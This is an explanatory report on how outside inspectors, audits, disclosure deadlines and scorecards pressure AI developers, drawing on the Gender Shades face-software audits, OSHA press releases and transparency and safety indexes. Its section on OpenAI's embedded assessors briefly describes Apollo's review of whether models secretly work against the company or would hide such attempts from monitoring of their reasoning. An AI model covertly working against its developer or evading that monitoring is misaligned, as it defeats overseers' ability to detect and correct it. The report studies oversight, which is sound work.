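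A developer can also give one inspector more access than another. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute until after its release, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports, although the institute's earlier tests had improved Anthropic's safeguards. The institute can still find faults after release, but it has lost the chance to report them before anyone depends on the model, when they are easiest to repair.

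### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. Such a rule prevents a company from buying a particular verdict, but an evaluator may still worry about losing the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC (2026) whether an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report would stop getting work.

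METR avoids part of this problem by relying on donors for funding, but it still depends on developers for access. In August it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months. Shlegeris says that Redwood is less exposed, because losing its official ties with developers would be a nuisance but wouldn't threaten its existence. An evaluator with other useful work can more easily risk offending a developer.

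Anthropic's policy on payment looks inconsistent. It expects evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Yet it pays Accenture directly for tests of safeguards and model behaviour by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic said it paid because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. Until then, a developer that refused to pay evaluators would have to rely on the few with rich donors.

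The same few evaluators do much of the outside work that system cards describe, across several developers. Outsiders carried out only about 166 of the 519 evaluations that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced. Some evaluators receive money from a developer whose models they test, and a small group of charities, companies and governments provides most of the known funding. The count doesn't measure how thorough each evaluation was, and it leaves out undisclosed funders. But it suggests that a few donors or developers could greatly reduce outside testing by withdrawing.

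### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the most detailed of those made public. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for secretly working against the company, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any attempt would be visible in their reasoning.

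Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training created and one on testing, internal use and detection. Each will set out methods, conclusions and limits, including any questions that Apollo couldn't assess. Under the publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

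Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers overrode a warning, and Apollo finds no document that proves it. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can't repeat what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, which is an improvement on the monitoring project, where they might not have known.

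The other three have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of model behaviour that OpenAI runs after training, according to ITPro. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work. The faults Goodfire finds may well get fixed, because the researchers it reports to can fix them, but if those researchers don't, outsiders will have little to act on.

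Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and critics say that none of the four has it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee is unlikely to report a fault in confidence on those terms.

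Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the magazine's criticisms are based on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. Mowshowitz agrees that the agreements fall short of the pledge, though he welcomes them and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

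OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Starting with a trial period is reasonable, especially for a company worried that evaluators could take its secrets to rivals, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic could give METR broader access a month earlier. The agreements also specify little about what OpenAI must do with a finding, so the company would decide how to respond even if assessors had full access.

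### Staff who talk to inspectors

Inspectors depend on employees to tell them where to look. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

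OpenAI disputes this, saying that an internal investigation found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their open letter. In a statement given in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies that it has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to discuss the details because it generally keeps such matters private.

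In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. If they did, OpenAI could have had a legitimate reason to dismiss them, since no company can let each employee decide which secrets to share. If they shared only what their work required, the dismissals punished them for helping an inspection. Outsiders can't tell which is true without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation.

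Whatever the answer, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after working with METR may become more cautious with evaluators, especially if the rules are unclear. CNBC quoted a post in which Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. He is an interested party, but the fear is plausible. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an assessor would protect both the company's secrets and the people who answer questions.

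The dismissed researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their case to cut ties with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI did not cut ties, and METR was one of the four assessors that signed with it in November, though for a smaller assessment than METR had wanted.

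## Publishing a finding that names the company

When an inspector publishes a finding and names the company, customers, reporters and lawmakers learn about it too. This should add outside pressure that private reporting lacks. The clearest evidence in AI comes from repeated tests of face-analysis software. Research on software security and workplace safety helps explain why some companies respond to publicity and others do not.

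### From publication to pressure

A published finding has to pass through four steps before it costs the company anything. Someone with a hold over the company must notice it, believe it, blame that company rather than the industry in general, and then do something the company would pay to avoid. In the decision rule, each party's p is the product of the chances at the four steps:

p = P(notices) × P(believes) × P(blames this company) × P(acts)

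Each chance is conditional on the finding having passed the earlier steps. In the invented example of a developer deciding whether to restrict a feature, large customers worth $300 million had a 10% chance of leaving, for an expected loss of $30 million. That 10% could combine an 80% chance that they notice the finding with a 50% chance at each of the three later steps, since 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1.

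Because the chances multiply, a company can halve the expected loss by halving any one of them. Suppose it attacks the inspector's methods and cuts the chance that customers believe the finding from 50% to 25%. The expected loss from customers drops to $15 million, and the total expected benefit of restricting the feature drops from $70 million to $55 million. The restriction costs $60 million, so the developer leaves the feature alone, even if the finding is correct.

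### Gender Shades

Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) recounts how Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some face software couldn't detect dark-skinned faces like hers. In 2017 she and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classify faces as male or female. The products came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. Some existing test sets were as much as 95% light-skinned, so the researchers built one with similar numbers of lighter and darker faces. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

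The Gender Shades study was well designed to put pressure on the companies it named. Its launch included a video and a website, and The New York Times covered it in February 2018. The researchers were independent of the companies and their rivals, which made the results easier to believe. The study also named three competitors, so a company that did nothing risked falling behind the other two. Several earlier studies had hidden the vendors' names or tested only one vendor.

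*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study hadn't named: Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company. The table shows the gap between each product's error rates on the group it handled worst and the group it handled best.

| Company | Named in the first study | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) | Days to a new version |
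|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.71 | 66 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.52 | 189 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 190 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.37 | – |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.50 | – |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% on the same group.

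There is good evidence that the finding prompted the changes at IBM and Microsoft. Both companies referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and an outside team confirmed the improvement on the original test. The evidence is weaker for Megvii, the company that makes Face++. The researchers found little public comment from Megvii, though they searched only English-language sources. Megvii released its new version a day after Microsoft's. It may have been responding to the audit or to its competitors, or it may have planned the update anyway.

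The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody ran the test on their products in 2017 and so nobody knows how much they had improved. If Amazon's gap had been 50 points then, it would have narrowed about as much as IBM's did. The researchers also didn't choose the two companies at random. They added Amazon after learning that it was promoting its product to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first study. Kairos knew about the problem and still had a large gap, which suggests that reading about a rival's fault puts less pressure on a company than being named does. But Kairos was also much smaller and may have had less money to fix the problem.

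Publication doesn't fully explain the named companies' changes. The researchers had sent the paper, without the company names, to all three on 19 December 2017, 52 days before the newspaper story. IBM Research's chief scientist, Ruchir Puri, told reporters that he responded to Buolamwini's email almost at once. IBM had results from an updated product ready when she presented the study in February, so it must have started work before the public heard about the fault. It also knew that publication was coming. Gender Shades is therefore evidence for the combined effect of a private warning and later publication, but not for the effect of either alone.

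The repair was also good for business because it made the named companies' products more accurate, with overall error rates falling by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. Statements from IBM and Microsoft suggest that much of the improvement came from more varied training data, which large companies can afford. In terms of the decision rule, B was substantial and C was probably modest. The audit shows that publicity can lead a company to make an affordable improvement sooner, but it doesn't test whether publicity can make a company give up revenue.

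IBM's update also shows why someone other than the developer should do the retest. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, using its own copy of the test. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the researchers counted all of them.

### Faults outside the test

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019. For classifying sex, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered.

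By then a public audit had also named Amazon, and its gap had almost disappeared. This is useful evidence because it compares the same company before and after it was named, but the comparison isn't clean. The faces were different, and celebrities may be easier for the software to classify.

The two audited companies, Microsoft and Amazon, did much worse at estimating age, a task that the earlier audits hadn't covered. The gap between groups was about 29 points for both. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public. Age is also harder to judge, which may explain some of the gap. Amazon's estimate was within eight years of the true age only 58% of the time. But difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Clarifai was no better at estimating age overall and had a gap of only 11 points.

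At least one company's response to Gender Shades created a new problem. IBM assembled a database of a million face images to help developers measure and reduce bias. It took the images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition database. Anyone who only counted company responses would count this one as a success for the inspectors.

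### Amazon's reply

Amazon criticized the second audit the day after its results appeared in January 2019. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the paper misleading. He argued mainly that it had tested facial analysis, which estimates features such as a person's sex, while police use facial recognition, which matches one face to another. The technology think tank ITIF drew the same distinction in its *Note to Press* (2019).

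Wood also objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of the product, Rekognition, and hadn't said what confidence threshold they applied. He wrote that Amazon's own test, on 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference in accuracy.

The distinction between analysis and recognition is correct, and Wood could fairly complain that the paper described its aim as exposing weaknesses in facial recognition products. But the distinction doesn't refute the finding that Rekognition was bad at classifying darker-skinned women. A group of AI researchers that included Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio replied that bias in one kind of system is a reason to worry about the other. NIST's tests of 189 algorithms later that year supported their concern about the industry, though the tests didn't show how well Amazon's own matching worked. Depending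 on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

The complaint about the version tested is stronger. The researchers ran their test in August 2018, Amazon updated Rekognition in November, and the results came out in January. Anyone who read them as a description of the current product might have been misled. Buolamwini replied, in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, that some customers keep using old versions, and she asked how many had moved to the new one. She also said that software can report high confidence in a wrong result, and that people often keep the default settings.

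Nobody outside Amazon knows what prompted the November update. Buolamwini had emailed its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, that summer, and the American Civil Liberties Union had separately tested Rekognition and criticised it. Amazon might have planned the update before hearing from either of them. Wood did not credit anyone outside the company. Under the Belfer Center's definition, the update would not count as a response to a finding, even though the fault had nearly disappeared by the following October. It may be one of the silent fixes that such counts miss.

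The audit doesn't seem to have worried the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, one of Rekognition's few publicly known police customers, which used it to search about 350,000 mug shots. An analyst there told reporters that a human made the final decision, so any bias in the software would not affect what police did. That is doubtful, because the software chooses which faces the human sees, but a customer who accepts the analyst's argument has no reason to drop Rekognition over bias.

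### The halt to police use

Amazon eventually gave up some business when it announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology on 10 June 2020. In *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, the digital rights group Access Now described Buolamwini and Raji's work as instrumental in revealing the bias. It also credited years of pressure from campaigners and investors.

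In *We are implementing a one year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon explained that Congress seemed ready to regulate the technology and might need a year to do it. Amazon didn't mention the audits. It announced the moratorium more than 16 months after its audit results appeared and two days after IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) places the announcement at the height of the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

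The audits were probably at most a contributing cause of the moratorium. The fault they had found in Rekognition was almost gone by then, at least on celebrity faces, so Amazon can't have adopted the moratorium to fix it. But people with more influence over Amazon used the audits as evidence. Shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling the technology to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. When the protests made police technology a national issue, critics already had measurements to cite.

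This sequence fits the prediction that costly changes need more pressure. The companies improved their software within months of a finding, but they stopped selling it to police only after a national protest movement. The fit isn't perfect, because police sales may have been worth little to a company as large as Amazon.

The moratorium was also narrower than it seemed. Amazon extended it indefinitely in May 2021, but Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found that the terms of service apply it only to the comparison of faces by police in criminal investigations. That limit first appeared in archived copies of the terms 16 days after Amazon announced the moratorium. In 2024 a US government inventory showed that the FBI was starting a Rekognition project. Amazon replied that the product has many uses unrelated to faces and that nothing in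 the inventory showed a breach. A former employee has alleged in a UK lawsuit that Amazon sold the technology to British police, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, while the company maintains that it has kept its promise. Outsiders can't check a promise about customers by buying access to the product, as they can with error rates.

### Software flaws and disclosure deadlines

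Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. Publishing early pressures the vendor in a way Gender Shades did not, because attackers can use the flaw against the vendor's customers.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, compared how quickly vendors fixed flaws before and after the flaws became public. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely (2.37 times as likely) to release a patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. In a revised version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), they similarly estimated that disclosure makes a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment.

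In an invented example, a vendor has a 1% chance each day of patching a flaw that only it knows about, so the average wait for a patch is 100 days. If publishing the flaw raises the daily chance to 2.4%, the average wait falls to about 42 days.

Vendors also responded more slowly to reports that hadn't come through CERT, a centre that analyses flaws and passes them to vendors. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT had better lines of communication and that its analysis was valuable to vendors. A little-known inspector may therefore get a faster response by having a trusted body confirm the finding first.

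Flaws in these studies weren't chosen for publication at random, which can reverse the apparent effect of publishing them. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalyzed data that the researchers had released. In the raw figures, public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones, probably because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix dangerous flaws first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the blogger concluded that patches for private flaws took about 35% longer. The estimate from a later model was 63%.

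That conclusion appears to support publication, though with a smaller effect than the original study found. But the blogger rated the first model as very poor, and the result may be backwards. The blogger describes the main variable as 1 for private disclosure and 0 for public disclosure. In a model of this type, a positive effect would then mean that privately disclosed flaws were patched sooner. The blogger either described the variable wrongly or drew the wrong conclusion, so the reanalysis neither confirms nor overturns the original result.

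The raw figures show why comparing private and public findings about AI could be misleading. If inspectors report the most alarming faults privately to the developer and publish the milder ones, private reporting will look more effective even if publication adds pressure.

Faster patches also don't necessarily make users safer. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to patch a secret flaw but only 31 days to patch a published one. Users get the patch 29 days sooner, but for those 31 days every attacker can read about the flaw. Whether publishing makes users safer depends on how many attackers would have found the flaw anyway.

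A disclosure deadline is a compromise in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and tells the vendor when the details will become public, whether or not a patch is ready. The vendor has time to fix the flaw but can't keep it secret by ignoring the report. Under the decision rule, p will rise on a known date, and the vendor can avoid most of the resulting loss by finishing the repair first. Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed this approach when they gave the three companies notice before publishing.

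An inspector can set a deadline only if it is free to publish. METR's newer terms with Anthropic would mostly let it set one, but its terms for testing GPT-5.6 Sol would not have. Academics who test public products don't need a developer's permission, though many lack legal protection.

The best-documented repairs by AI developers in 2025 and 2026, such as OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent, followed private reports. These cases show that developers can act quickly without a public deadline, but not what happens to reports they would rather ignore. There seems to be no AI study like Arora's that compares repair times before and after publication.

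A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can repair it for every user at once, while the software in that study stayed vulnerable until each customer installed the patch. This favours short deadlines for ordinary security flaws. But some faults, such as weaknesses in a model's safeguards, may have no complete fix. The developer could do everything possible and still miss the deadline, and publishing the attack method would then mostly help attackers. An inspector can instead publish the result and withhold the method, as GAO did. The press and customers can still react, though the developer has less reason to fear immediate attacks.

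### Publicity backed by fines

Restaurant hygiene grades are a familiar example of publicity aimed at customers. Health inspectors assign the grades, and restaurants post them where diners can see them. The economists Jin and Leslie reported that posting grades worked, but a 2019 reanalysis by Ho and colleagues disputed their result, so the grades are weak evidence that businesses fix their faults once customers know about them. Health authorities can also close a dirty restaurant, so even an undisputed success wouldn't show what publicity achieves without enforcement.

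Workplace safety offers stronger evidence about the effect of publicity. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules. A penalty of at least $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region, led to a press release, while a smaller one usually didn't. Johnson (2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment in *Regulation by Shaming*. A plant with a penalty just above the cutoff is probably much like a plant just below it, except that local newspapers hear about the first one. If workplaces near the first plant then become safer than those near the second, the publicity is the likely cause.

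*Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's study, reports that after a press release, other workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. By comparison, other research had found that an ordinary OSHA inspection reduces later violations by 48% at the inspected workplace. A press release can influence many workplaces at once, and Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one release did.

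The study compares fines with publicity to fines without it, so it measures what publicity adds to enforcement. The press releases generally followed fines of at least $40,000 from OSHA, which could also inspect and fine neighbouring plants. A manager who read about a neighbouring plant's faults also learned how much OSHA had fined it. The study therefore does not show that an AI evaluator could do without a regulator by publicising its findings.

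Neighbouring workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Fear of fines doesn't fully explain this, because OSHA could fine companies everywhere. The difference suggests that publicity worked by helping workers demand safer conditions. Where unions were weak, managers could presumably read the same kind of news, but few people could make them act on it. Noticing a finding achieves little without this pressure, which is the last of the four steps.

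Employees might play a similar part at AI developers. Johnson mentioned workers at Google who use social media to publicise their employer's bad practices, and losing skilled researchers over a published finding could be expensive for a developer. But employees can't press for a repair if the developer has kept the only report from them.

The two studies found sharply different results for companies that nobody named. Unnamed workplaces near the plants that OSHA publicised improved a great deal. Among sellers of face software, Clarifai still had a gap of 19 points some 20 months after Gender Shades became public, and Amazon and Kairos had large gaps in the second audit. One plausible reason is that a neighbouring factory could be fined next, while an unnamed software company risked only appearing in a future paper. Other explanations are possible because earlier results for the software companies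 are missing. Even so, an AI evaluator who finds a fault in one developer's model shouldn't assume that rivals will check their own, and will probably achieve more by testing and naming several developers at once.

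## Scorecards and the tracking of public promises

To produce a scorecard, raters score every leading developer against the same criteria, publish the results side by side, and repeat the process a year or so later. Each company can see which rivals did better and has until the next edition to catch up. The two main scorecards for AI developers have brought some change, mostly in what companies publish about themselves. Much of that change didn't last, and several of the best-rated companies have since weakened their most demanding promises.

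### How a repeated rating is meant to work

Under the decision rule, a scorecard mainly raises p. Reporters can follow a ranking more easily than a technical report, and a company can't blame the whole industry for a fault when a rival has scored better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) explicitly aims to create "reputational pressure" to offset the commercial rewards of moving fast.

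Scorecards may work through a company's own staff as much as through outside pressure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) argues that an index sets concrete targets and helps employees who already want their company to be more open. It cites Kogen's study of an older ranking that rated 26 technology companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the ranking organisation's internal documents, interviewed people at companies and civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had clear influence. No comparable study of AI scorecards exists, so the evidence on them comes mostly from the scores themselves.

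Scores from different years are comparable only if the criteria stay the same. But AI changes quickly, so raters who never revise their criteria end up measuring things that no longer matter much.

### Stanford's Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, rates how much companies disclose, not how safe their models are. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer reveals the wages of the people who prepare its training data. For the first edition in October 2023, the team searched for public information on ten companies. Scores ranged from 12 to 54, with a mean of 37. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the team hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve.

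Seven months later, the mean score was 58. The team kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to file their own reports, and 14 of the 19 it approached did. On average, a company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to its score and accounted for about two-thirds of the 21-point rise. This is good evidence that the rating changed what companies did, because they released the information as part of the rating process.

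There is less evidence that companies disclosed more because the bad grades of 2023 had embarrassed them. Six of the 14 companies were new to the index, and they scored only about one point less than the eight that had been in the first edition. After Gender Shades, by contrast, the companies named in the first audit did far better than the newcomers. The index scores may hide some effect of the earlier grades, because open developers tend to disclose more, and three of the six newcomers released their models openly, compared with three of the other eight. But it's quite possible that companies disclosed more simply because someone sent them a form to fill in.

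For the third edition, in December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 old ones and left only nine unchanged. The mean fell to 41. Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
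| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mean of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Mean of all rated companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |

(Wan and colleagues give slightly different 2025 scores for Anthropic and Meta in some passages.)

Some of the fall comes from how the scores were produced. Stanford HAI, the university institute that publicised the results, cautions that this was the first edition to change the criteria, and many of the new ones are stricter. Anthropic also stopped filing its own report, so the raters had to search for the information themselves. Companies that filed reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't, partly because only they could disclose information that wasn't already public.

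Neither explanation fully accounts for the lower scores. OpenAI and Meta filed reports in both years, and their scores still fell sharply. OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, so a company that wanted to meet the stricter criteria could.

AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had started near the bottom, held on to their early gains best. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. Large developers generally finished in the middle of the table, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, the pressure from a ranking depends on how badly other developers score. Meta lost nearly half its score in a year and still finished well above xAI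 and the image company Midjourney, which got 14 points each.

Companies can also decline to take part. Only seven of the 23 companies the team approached for the 2025 edition filed reports. Microsoft, which had filed one in 2024, declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit firms that sell to businesses. The second explanation is odd, because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

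Wan and colleagues expected the law to do better on training data, where companies disclose least. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data they train on. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Smaller developers had published summaries, and four of the five summaries the researchers assessed passed. But the EU couldn't penalize anyone for breaking the rule until August 2026. Without penalties, the legal requirement had apparently done no more than low scores to make these companies open about their training data.

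### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades a wider range of conduct, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for keeping control of very capable systems. A panel of outside experts gives each company letter grades based on public material and a voluntary company survey.

IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* reported that in the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, including an F for Meta. The two most recent editions show little overall progress since then.

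| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | No |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one scored higher and four scored lower. The panel may have become stricter, since its members choose how much weight to give each piece of evidence and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The panel also isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Those views cast more doubt on the absolute level of the grades than on the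 order of the companies.

Meta's rise from an F to a D+ is the best candidate for a case in which grading changed a company's behavior. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework, but it also notes that five companies, including Meta, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the grades may have played no part.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He noted that more than half of them now answer it, compared with almost no interest at first. Participation has risen since 2024 but seems to have stalled. Five of eight companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2026, five of nine did. xAI answered in 2025 and then stopped. Companies that expect a failing grade may see little reason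 to take part.

### Checking promises

Other raters judge companies by their own promises, so the companies can't easily call the standard unfair. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13%, and the average was 53%.

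A company with a low score may still have kept its promises, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but some may have had good security but chosen not to describe it. Apple also had only five months to meet its commitments, because it signed a year later than the first group. A high score doesn't prove that the promises changed what a company did, since a company gets a point for advancing safety research even if it would have done the research anyway.

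Some evidence suggests that a second rating helped with the worst result. In the 2025 Transparency Index, eight of 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so for the first time because of the index. The two studies covered different companies, so the improvement is smaller than it looks.

A promise with a deadline is easier to check. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish policies for evaluating severe risks, including the "red lines" they would not cross. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, tracked what they had published by the deadline of 10 February 2025. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and gave six of those ten an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. Seventeen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still asking Mistral, one of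 the ten, to publish a full safety framework.

Publishing a framework may not commit a company to much, however. Researchers scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible criteria don't fully explain the low scores, although it's unsurprising that a young industry does badly against the standards of much older ones. The researchers also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code was vague in the same way.

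### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made an unusually clear promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a revised policy on 24 February 2026, citing competition, and will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change that month under the title *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

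A serious argument for such a condition is that if Anthropic stopped while a less careful rival kept going, the public might face the same dangers slightly later, from a company with weaker safeguards. A company can also consistently support a pause for everyone while refusing to pause alone. But if every developer adopts the condition, nobody has to pause in a close race, because nobody has a significant lead. Outsiders would also struggle to judge the size of a lead, so they could rarely show that a company had broken the new promise.

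The revision did little harm to Anthropic's standing on the scorecard. The Future of Life Institute criticised the change and asked Anthropic to reverse it, but Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place, and its B- for safety frameworks was the highest grade in that category. Its overall score was 2.64 in summer 2025, before the revision, and 2.66 a year later.

Averaging explains part of this. Weighting the six categories equally roughly reproduces the published scores. With that weighting, a drop of one full letter grade in the safety frameworks category would have lowered Anthropic's score by 0.17 points, and it led OpenAI by 0.38. To lose first place, its grade in that category would have had to fall from a B- almost to an F. A company can therefore withdraw its most demanding promise and stay at the top by doing well on easier criteria, such as publishing its models' instructions.

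The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges similar to Anthropic's, some of them with conditions about competitors. When four companies retreat together, critics tend to blame the industry, and a ranking has no better-behaved rival to serve as an example. Axios's headline referred to "AI companies" rather than Anthropic.

Anthropic may also have lost the trust of some staff or customers, which the scorecard doesn't capture and nobody has measured. But a pause could cost a frontier developer a great deal of revenue, so under the decision rule the damage to its reputation would have to be very large to make it keep the promise. The revised policy relies more on published risk reports, such as those that METR has reviewed. These reports give outsiders more to inspect, but they don't oblige Anthropic to stop if an inspector finds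 a serious problem.

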